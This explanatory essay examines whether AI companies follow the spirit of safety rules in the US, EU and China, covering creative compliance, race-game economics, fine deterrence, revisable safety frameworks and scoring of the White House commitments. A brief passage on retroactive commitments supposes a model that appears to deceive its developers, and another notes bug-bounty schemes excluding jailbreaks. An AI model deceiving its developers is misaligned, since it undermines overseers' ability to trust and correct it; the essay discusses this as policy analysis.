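# Whether AI Companies Follow the Spirit of Safety Rules, and How the United States, the European Union and China Oversee Them

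## What it means to follow the spirit of a safety rule

AI safety rules are the promises and laws that govern how a company tests, secures and reports on the AI models it builds. Some are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires. Others are statutes or official regulations. The United States, the European Union and China each rely on a different mix. Much of the recent rule-making concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that train them.

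A company can follow the wording of any of these rules and still defeat the rule's purpose. Outsiders have trouble telling when that happens because they see little of what goes on inside a developer. The company chooses which tests to run on an unreleased model, how thoroughly to probe it, what to do about a bad result and how much to publish. In May 2024, 16 companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said that neither the public nor government leaders could see enough to assess the risks of frontier models.

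The best-known frontier developers are American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the strongest reputation for caution. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built the Llama models and released them for others to download. Chinese developers include Zhipu.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek, whose R1 model set off a record fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares in January 2025.

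Several public bodies oversee AI companies. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of dangerous incidents, and the state's Attorney General can sue developers. New York's law provides for a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. At the federal level, the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the wider shift in focus from risk to opportunity, across many governments, of which this change was part. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, the legal term for models that can perform many different tasks and fit into many products. China's main regulator of public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

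### Letter, spirit and creative compliance

The letter of a rule is what its wording requires on a narrow reading. Its spirit is the purpose behind it, as far as the rule's text, history and stated aims show that purpose. People care about the spirit as well as the letter. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) found in *The letter versus the spirit of the law* that someone can attract blame without technically breaking a law.

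Philosophers of law have debated the distinction between a rule's wording and its purpose since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed about a rule against vehicles in a park. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) recounts the exchange. Hart held that the wording settles most cases. People can argue about roller skates, but a car is a vehicle and must stay out. Fuller asked about patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it endangers nobody, and Fuller concluded that even the easy cases depend on knowing what the rule is for.

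A company practises creative compliance when it arranges its conduct to fit a rule's wording while defeating the rule's purpose. The classic studies come from tax and accounting, where McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, distinguishes it from willing compliance, grudging compliance and plain rule-breaking. British financial firms, for example, avoided a payroll contribution by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which employees could sell at once but which no recognised exchange traded.

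McBarnet's accounting example involves a rule closer to those AI companies face, because it depends on a definition. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. A firm counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled who sat on its board. To avoid this, a company would set up a second firm and split the shares equally with its bank. Each side appointed half the directors, but the company's directors had two votes for every one of the bank's. The company therefore controlled every decision without meeting either test, and kept the second firm's debts out of its accounts. Well-known companies did this routinely in the 1980s.

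McBarnet argues that precise thresholds make such schemes easier because lawyers can use the exact wording to work out how to avoid the rule. Regulators in several fields have therefore moved towards broad principles and towards judging the substance of a transaction over its form. The schemes also require an attitude that treats the law as raw material. They are hard to punish because the company can call its conduct perfectly legal until a court rules otherwise.

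Claiming to follow the spirit of a rule can be as self-serving as relying on its wording. *Creative Non-compliance* (2021), based on interviews and focus groups during the first British Covid lockdown, describes people who broke the wording of the restrictions and justified it by saying they had kept to the spirit.

### When a new model becomes an "update"

Suppose a rule requires developers to test every new model before release. A company tests a model in March. In September it releases a more capable one under the same name, calls it an update and runs no new safety tests. The company can plausibly argue that it followed the letter of the rule, because the rule covers new models and does not define "new".

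The purpose of the testing rule is presumably to find dangerous abilities before the public can use the model, and whether the company served that purpose depends mostly on how much the model changed. If engineers only fixed a fault in how it formats tables, the March results still apply. If they trained it for another four months and it can now break into computer systems that it couldn't break into in March, the old results offer no reassurance. It also matters whether the company ran tests under another heading, and how good they were. Other relevant facts are whether staff called it a new model until somebody remembered the testing rule, and whether the company had treated smaller changes as new models when the label had no consequences. Most of this information is in internal records, while outsiders see only the label, the marketing and perhaps some benchmark scores.

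Google faced a similar dispute in February 2026, which Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies. Google released an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's own policy calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, risks and test results. Gallagher infers from the timing and scores that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.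 If the additional evaluations were thorough, Google may still have served much of the policy's purpose, but the public had only the older model's results to judge by.

Lawmakers anticipated this problem. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a report before or alongside the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. But according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, each large developer describes its own way of deciding whether a modification is substantial. The EU's rules depend less on what a model is called. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of official guidance, the Commission counts later development by the original provider as part of the same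 model's life. Under *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a material change in what the model can do triggers a new assessment, whether the change comes from further training, new tools or more computing power in use. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish the assessment before the changed model reaches the market. This approach is much closer to the purpose of the rules, though the company is still the first to judge what is material.

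### Honest disagreement about a purpose

Even people who had seen every internal record could disagree in good faith about the September release, because they can mean different things by a rule's purpose. It may be what the rule's makers originally intended, the goal that best justifies the rule morally, or the goal the rule serves in current practice, as de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues set out in *Purposes in Law and in Life* (2022). In the invented case, the lawmakers may have had only large new training runs in mind. The best moral argument for the rule would cover any untested dangerous ability, however it arose. If regulators have seen companies release untested updates for two years and not objected, current practice suggests a narrower purpose.

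Across four experiments with laypeople and lawyers, de Almeida and colleagues found that people's judgments mostly tracked current practice. If that carries over to AI, an industry could narrow people's view of a safety rule's purpose by doing less each year.

A law's purposes can also compete. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rodriguez v. United States* contains the standard warning that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs", since choosing what to sacrifice is the legislature's job. California's legislators wanted SB 53 to alert the public to serious risks and to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The spirit of a rule can be more lenient than its wording. An American fisherman, John Yates, had undersized fish thrown overboard, and a court convicted him under a rule against destroying a "tangible object". Congress had aimed that rule at financial fraud, and the main opinion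 in the Supreme Court relied on that purpose to read it more narrowly.

Ordinary intuitions do not settle such cases. Struchiner and colleagues told 272 volunteers about a restaurant that bans dogs to keep them from bothering customers. Ninety per cent said that a quiet dog broke the rule, though it bothered hardly anyone. They split almost evenly over a guide dog, with 48% saying it broke the rule. In a larger experiment, people leaned towards the letter of the rule. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) reports that it had more than 5,000 participants in 15 countries. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, by Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, reports that legal experts were more willing than laypeople to set aside their moral view of the act.

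It is quite normal for a company lawyer to read a safety rule narrowly, and there are decent reasons to do so. Clear wording lets people with different values know in advance what others expect of them, and it limits an official's power to invent breaches afterwards. The EU's drafters took a different approach for AI. Companies that sign the code accept that its measures need "purposive interpretation", because the technology changes too fast for fixed wording to keep up. When a company adopted a narrow reading, and how open it was about it, are probably better evidence of bad faith than the reading itself. A company that first adopted the reading in launch week looks more suspect than one that adopted it early, said so openly and kept to it when that was expensive.

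### What "trust" can mean

Trusting a company to follow the spirit of a rule can mean believing that its leaders have good intentions, expecting it to behave well when a rival is about to launch and it would lose customers by waiting, or relying on conduct that outsiders can check. People shift between these meanings, but a company can earn one kind of trust without the others.

Anthropic's experience shows that a safety policy can create pressure to act against the intentions behind it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original safety policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because acknowledging those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He also said that he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Gallagher reports both statements, and both can be true, but outsiders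 have to take Karnofsky's word for the second.

Safety rules rely least on anyone's good character when they require conduct that others can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state lets companies design their own precautions, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and public bodies then verify what the companies claim, though how much verification actually takes place is a separate question.

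### From the Seoul promises to law

The precautions in that bargain take the form of a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A few developers had one before 2024. The Seoul commitments, which followed looser promises to the White House in 2023, made having a framework a general expectation. All five American developers above signed them, as did Amazon, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

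Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to assign staff and resources to the work and to be open about how they carried it out.

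The text leaves companies a good deal of room. They choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and can withhold information that is commercially sensitive enough. They can also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. This flexibility is sensible in a young field, but a company could use it to weaken its framework considerably, post an explanation and arguably stay within the letter of what it signed. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who later co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, praised the commitments on the day and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

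Later regulation built on the companies' documents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* interprets the act as requiring frameworks identical to California's. In the EU, developers of the riskiest models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, which commits them to having a state-of-the-art framework and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy.

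A developer that ignores its own framework may therefore now be breaking the law, which was not so in 2024. But the developer still writes the framework and does most of the checking, which Gallagher regards as the central flaw. Defenders reply that legislators could not write good technical standards for a technology that changes this fast. Both may be right. Either way, a more exact promise gives a company more ways to break the law, so a cautious lawyer will advise vagueness.

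### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic theory can show when serving a rule's purpose costs a company more than evading it, but not what any particular company did. Studies that score companies against their promises give more direct evidence of conduct and allow comparison. However, they depend largely on published documents, so they are better at detecting a missing report than one with little substance. Records of disputed releases and rewritten frameworks sometimes reveal timing and motive, but they are a skewed sample because people rarely write about releases that followed the rules.

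Experiments and the history of other industries can isolate causes that are hard to separate in AI companies' own records, such as the effect of an inspector's income depending on the firm under inspection, but the findings may not apply to AI. Statutes establish what a government may do, and enforcement records show whether it does it. For AI, the enforcement records are short. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines, of the EU's duties for general-purpose models. That same year, American, European and Chinese authorities had to respond to some of the same incidents. Their responses offer the closest available approximation to a direct comparison of the three systems, but they cover very few cases.

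## Theory: what companies gain and lose by serving a rule's purpose

The main thing a company loses by serving a safety rule's purpose is time. It tests for longer, finds more problems to fix and releases later, when a rival that tested less may already have signed up its customers. Economists study this pressure with race models, in which each company chooses between speed and care, and its reward depends on what the others choose. The models are heavily simplified, but they show what would have to change in a market or a law for care to become more profitable than speed.

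### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a game simple enough to work through by hand. Two companies develop a product over several rounds, and in each round a company either works carefully, which moves it forward one step, or cuts corners, which moves it forward 1.5. Each company earns 1 in a round if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 2.4 and the careful one earns 0.6. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize, and the companies split it if they tie. The prize is 100 according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later study using the same game. Cutting corners also builds up a risk that the company loses everything it has earned, including the prize.

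Suppose, for illustration, that the race lasts nine rounds, each company keeps to one approach throughout, and cutting corners in every round carries a 30% risk of losing everything. The average payoffs are then as follows, with A's first.

| | B works carefully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A works carefully | 59, 59 | 5, 85 |
| A cuts corners | 85, 5 | 48, 48 |

If both companies are careful, each earns 9 along the way and half the prize of 100, for a total of 59. If only A cuts corners, it earns about 22 along the way and wins the whole prize, for a total of 122. It has a 70% chance of keeping that total, so its expected payoff is 85. A therefore does better by cutting corners whether B is careful (85 instead of 59) or cuts corners too (48 instead of 5). B reasons in the same way, so both end up with 48 instead of 59. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

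It arises only at some levels of risk. Below about 13%, the companies earn more when both cut corners than when both are careful, though the public may prefer that both be careful. Above about 51%, a company does best by being careful if its rival is too, but it still cuts corners if it expects its rival to, unless disaster is almost certain. The companies then face a coordination problem, and leaders of AI companies have described their own position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

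In this game a disaster ruins only the company that caused it. An AI catastrophe could ruin both companies, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that harm falling equally on all companies does not affect what each one decides. If B will release a dangerous model anyway, A suffers the same harm whether or not it releases one first, so the danger gives A no reason to hold back. This reasoning fails if A's restraint would lead B to hold back too.

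Companies may stay careful because they compete again with every new model. Suppose each stays careful until it sees the other cut corners, and then cuts corners in every later race. A company that cheats gains 26 once and loses 11 in each race afterwards. Cheating is not worthwhile if the company values the next race at least 70% as much as the present one. If its rival takes two races to notice, the figure rises to 83%, so restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they do.

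In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same effect in a richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of the research. If the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can persist, and at high levels only restraint can. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. However, in *Racing to Ruin*, faster observation can tempt each firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

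A penalty works more directly. In the table, an expected penalty of more than 42 for cutting corners makes careful work the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty of 30 is enough only if the company is roughly three-quarters sure that its rival will be careful too. More generally, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so, does well when all are careful, does badly when all are careless, loses little by being the only careful one, and gains little by being the only careless one.

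Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the present industry, and says that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If B will cut corners whatever A does, A cannot win B's cooperation by setting an example, and only a penalty that also applies to B will help. Karnofsky was defending his own employer's decision to loosen its policy, so he had an interest in the conclusion. But *Racing to Ruin* supports part of his reasoning. It finds that both firms race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop.

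### When a breach pays

A company will discount a penalty that it may never have to pay. In the simplest model, a breach pays when G > p × F, where G is the company's gain, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the authorities detect the breach and impose the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a version of this condition to India's data-protection law and adds reputational harm to the fine. In its worked example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a breach risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a further 1 billion in lost reputation, so compliance is cheaper even if the chance of paying is only 3%. With fines that large, deterrence depends mainly on whether the regulator has the capacity to catch breaches. Companies may watch for that capacity, and *Both eyes open* (2023) models some that develop safely only if they see that the regulator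 has invested in good vetting.

For frontier AI, the fine can be too small to deter a violation. A company that earns $20 billion a year and skips a safety step to release a model one month early would save little on the step itself. Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that recent American safety bills would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, mostly through complexity, staffing and delay. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that budget shares understate how much compliance slows a company, since lawyers make up about 2.5% of Facebook's staff but slow the business by far more than that. On both accounts, delay matters more than the cost of testing, so the gain to estimate is the value of releasing the model a month earlier.

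A month's revenue is about $1.67 billion. I assume that 40% of it is profit after the cost of running the models. I leave out research spending because the company has already paid for the model by the time it chooses a release date. The 40% is close to an analyst's estimate of 44% for Anthropic, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*. OpenAI's 2025 revenue and cost of revenue, reported in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, imply a similar 43%. A stricter measure would also subtract research and other overheads, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 11% in the third quarter of 2026.

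An early release may also add much less than a full month's sales, since customers would have kept buying the older models. The figures below are therefore illustrative and cover three cases. The two fines are $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, and $600 million, which is 3% of turnover and the EU's maximum for a company of this size.

| Value of the extra month | Gain | Gain compared with a $1 million fine | Chance of paying at which a $600 million fine deters |
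|---|---|---|---|
| A full month's sales at a 40% margin | $667 million | 667 times as large | None: the gain exceeds the fine |
| A full month's sales at an 11% margin | $183 million | 183 times as large | 31% |
| A tenth of a month's sales at a 40% margin | $67 million | 67 times as large | 11% |

The $1 million fine is smaller than the company's gain in every case, so it fails even if the state catches every breach. In the mildest case, the company earns back the fine in about eleven hours, and the state would have to prove 67 violations to cancel out the gain. A fixed fine also matters less as a company grows. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to PYMNTS. A fine set as a share of turnover rises with the company's revenue.

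The larger fine can deter, but creative compliance weakens the deterrent by lowering p, the chance that the company is fined. A regulator has to notice the conduct and then persuade a court that it broke the rule. If the regulator notices half of such cases and wins one in five of those, p is 10%, just below the 11% needed to deter in the mildest case.

### Thresholds that companies judge for themselves

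The calculation assumes that everyone knows what counts as a breach. AI rules often have to cover dangers that no model yet poses, so their drafters cannot list every case. They can write an exact threshold, which may miss the danger when it comes, or a broad one, which needs interpretation. In a safety framework, the company usually interprets it.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky gives the example of a company that promises extra safeguards if its model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests this might mean a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months. Testing this directly would require novices to try to build the weapon, so companies use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. They have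 to decide which substitutes to use, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and what score counts as safe.

Each of those decisions can favour release even if it is defensible and nobody lies. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold, and the company can choose among three respectable tests, each with a 30% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests err independently and the company may rely on any one that clears the model, the chance of wrongly clearing it rises to about 66%.

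The company has good reason to prefer finding that a model has not crossed the line. If it finds a crossing, it must add safeguards or accept a delay right away, whereas a mistaken all-clear may not hurt it for years, and much of the harm would fall on other people. This imbalance was behind the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. He also thought that declaring a crossing there would have done the public little discernible good. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists the same incentive among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy.

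Anthropic has also made the less convenient decision. According to Karnofsky, it switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This counts in the company's favour, but it also means a less careful company could probably have defended the opposite decision for most of a year. In an earlier essay, Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin by starting safeguards when tests show that a dangerous ability is near. This helps, but the company still decides what counts as near.

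Turning the companies' promises into law may not make them invest more in safety. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a legal minimum no higher than what firms already do leaves their investment in safety unchanged, while an overly strict one can drive the supplier of the underlying AI model out of the market. Legislators who copy existing frameworks are likely to set a minimum close to what firms already do.

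### The case for trusting companies

A company may still serve a rule's purpose for reasons other than the fine, and its reputation can easily matter more. If news of a breach drove away 5% of the example company's customers for a year, the company would lose about $400 million in profit at the 40% margin. But customers will leave only if they hear about the breach and care about it. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out that most buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex AI system, and that waiting for visible failures is dangerous when a failure could be irreversible. A company is particularly unlikely to lose customers over creative compliance, because the dispute is about the wording of a policy that few of them have read.

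Many customers pay for reliability. Enterprises supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Asianet Newsable, and they want models that do what they ask. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary product quality. This is a good reason to expect companies to fix faults that hurt their buyers, but a much weaker reason to expect them to protect everyone else. A drug company, for example, gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon, and it suffers when the same filter blocks its chemists. Karnofsky mentions customers asking Anthropic for exemptions from such filters.

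Liability is meant to cover harm to outsiders, and it works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. Neither is assured with AI. Askell and colleagues give the example of declining trust in online information, which nobody could trace to one developer. Damage could also exceed what a company can pay. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the world an estimated $13.8 trillion in output by 2024, a figure that *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* offers as a reference point for catastrophic damage. That is about 14 times the $965 billion at which private investors valued Anthropic. A court could not collect the difference, so liability gives the company no financial reason to guard against that part of the damage.

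Staff who care about safety are a more direct protection. Askell and colleagues analyze the purely profit-driven company as a worst case, but they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them so. Karnofsky describes how a written policy helped careful employees at Anthropic. When people considered weakening a filter, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. But he warns that staff who care about safety but think a particular rule is pointless may work hard to meet "its letter rather than its spirit".

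Employees also do not control the money. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024, in an essay that Gallagher discusses, that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that hold back returns. They concluded that even a company founded for safety must act like a profit-maximiser to stay at the frontier. The companies' finances make this plausible. OpenAI made an operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to Jacobs, and raised $122 billion the following March. Anthropic has begun to report adjusted profits, but PYMNTS puts its infrastructure commitments at $518 billion or more. Still, pressure from funders does not necessarily decide every case. Investors can also lose a great deal from a scandal or a disaster, and a company's leaders may accept the cost of a safety commitment if it is small enough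 that funding continues.

A broader claim is that people can trust firms in democracies more because courts, the press and elections support all the other checks. An employee can take documents to a journalist, a prosecutor can sue without the head of government's permission, and voters can remove politicians who ignored the problem. In the deterrence condition, courts and the press raise p, while elections give legislators a reason to raise F. A government that faces no elections may be able to punish a company faster, but outsiders will find it harder to learn whether and why it did so.

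Companies in democracies can also use lobbying to reduce the penalty for a breach, or loosen its definition, before a law passes. Alexander's example is Nvidia, which lobbied repeatedly for permission to sell advanced chips to China. The administration kept proposing rule changes that would allow the sales, though none had gone through when he wrote. He also cites a report of widespread fear among policy experts who publish work against Nvidia's interests. If the report is accurate, corporate power was weakening public scrutiny as well as the law. The case concerns a chipmaker and export controls, so it is only suggestive about AI developers and safety rules. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, which may lead governments to compete for them by weakening regulation.

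The objection narrows the democratic argument but does not defeat it. Courts, journalists and voters can act on a flagrant breach with identifiable victims, and lobbyists will struggle to stop them. A dispute over whether an update brought a "material increase in performance" attracts much less attention. Democratic institutions therefore give more reason to expect companies to avoid openly defying safety rules than to expect them to serve the purpose of the vaguer ones.

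### Commitments that companies can revise

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies must be able to change their own commitments if nobody can write good rules for future AI at the first attempt. Nuclear regulators can quantify specific ways a reactor core might fail, and drug regulators can demand trials with predefined measures of success. AI developers have no comparable record for models that do not exist yet, and building a mature one could take decades. Karnofsky thought it unrealistic either to stop development for that long or to leave it unrestricted.

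He proposed that companies develop safety policies the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. On this view, a vague first policy is not a sign of bad faith. Critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them.

Three months earlier, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky had written that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities and that regulation would be necessary. In the meantime he favoured escape clauses, which let a company drop its limits if a rival without such limits is close to building a more capable model. With an escape clause, the careful company in the race game avoids the payoff of 5, but it also decides for itself when the rival is close enough.

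Hermle and Leicht had already taken the opposing view in their July essay, where they expected companies to discard these policies "once they become inconvenient". A right to revise makes that easier, because a company can present a retreat as a lesson learned. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and opinions split in much the same way. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, while Karnofsky called the change a correction of design flaws.

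Both sides expect companies to revise their policies, so the direction and timing of the revisions are better evidence of who is right than the fact that they happen. If companies are learning, some changes should make the policies stricter, and a company that finds it can't keep a promise should say so well before keeping it would hurt its business. If companies are giving way to commercial pressure, most changes should loosen the policies and come just before the old wording would delay a release.

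*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a way to stop thresholds from drifting upwards as models improve. Companies would honour the commitments they would have made several years ago, such as pausing if a model appeared to deceive its developers. Somebody would still have to decide what a company would have promised in 2020, and the company would have a strong incentive to understate how cautious it was then.

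## Scoring studies: how many promises companies have kept

If companies respond to incentives as the theory suggests, they should do best on promises that cost little or help sales, and worst on promises that are expensive or hard for outsiders to check. Several groups of researchers have scored AI companies item by item, and their results provide a rough test of this.

### The eight White House commitments

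The first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government were eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. These commitments are separate from the White House Accord that six company leaders signed in September 2026. The companies promised to:

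- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them;
- publish their models' capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety test results;
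- research risks to society, protect privacy and children, and empower their trust and safety teams;
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand AI.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company behind the frontier could have argued that the promises applied to none of its products. The September text instead covered models more powerful overall than the company's own best model. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The White House did not set up a way to monitor them.

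### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They accepted only material the companies had published themselves, not leaks or press reports.

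Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 75.6% of the scores. The team calls this substantial agreement, though two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the cases where the two differed, many of which arose from vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

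The pattern across promises roughly fits the theory. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. Securing model weights well is expensive, and customers rarely see it. The average score on that promise was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

Companies may have scored low on security for more innocent reasons, however. Publishing security details can help a thief, and some signatories largely do not develop models. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness would be unwise, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

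Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, and the researchers suspect that the promises fitted the earlier group's business better. Inflection's score supports this, because it signed in July but scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%, and they were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. Being a large frontier developer probably mattered more than signing early.

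### What it takes to earn a point

The promise to empower trust and safety teams shows what these percentages measure. A company earns the point if it publicly identifies such a team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection earned it with documents describing safety assessments before launch and teams with authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, did not earn it.

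The indicator measures whether a company has documented a promise, which is related to keeping it but easier to fake. A company with a large and powerful safety team scores zero if it publishes nothing about the team. A company that publishes a description of its team's authority gets the point, even if its executives overrule the team before every launch.

A company therefore scores zero whether it broke its promise or kept it without publishing evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. The average of 53.3% is the share of indicators for which the researchers found adequate public evidence. Companies may have fulfilled a larger share, because some acted without saying so, or a smaller one, because some documents overstate what the company does.

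Some points also required very little. The average for marking AI-made content was 92.2%, the highest of any commitment, but eight of the 16 companies received full scores because they made no audio or image models. Without the four indicators for this commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but the researchers could not establish that members shared information about risks there.

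Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations. Wang and colleagues note, however, that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. This kept the scoring consistent, but it would also reward a company that took one visible step and left the larger problem alone.

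Companies can meet the wording of their promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws while missing much of its purpose. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported an assessment by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI developers' safety work. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had reward schemes, but the schemes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was worded vaguely enough that such a scheme arguably complied. But if the purpose was to find dangerous weaknesses in AI models, it made little sense to exclude jailbreaks.

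He also said that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models and so failed to meet the commitment. But Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI both points available for reward schemes. OpenAI may have widened its scheme in the meantime, or the assessors may have applied different standards.

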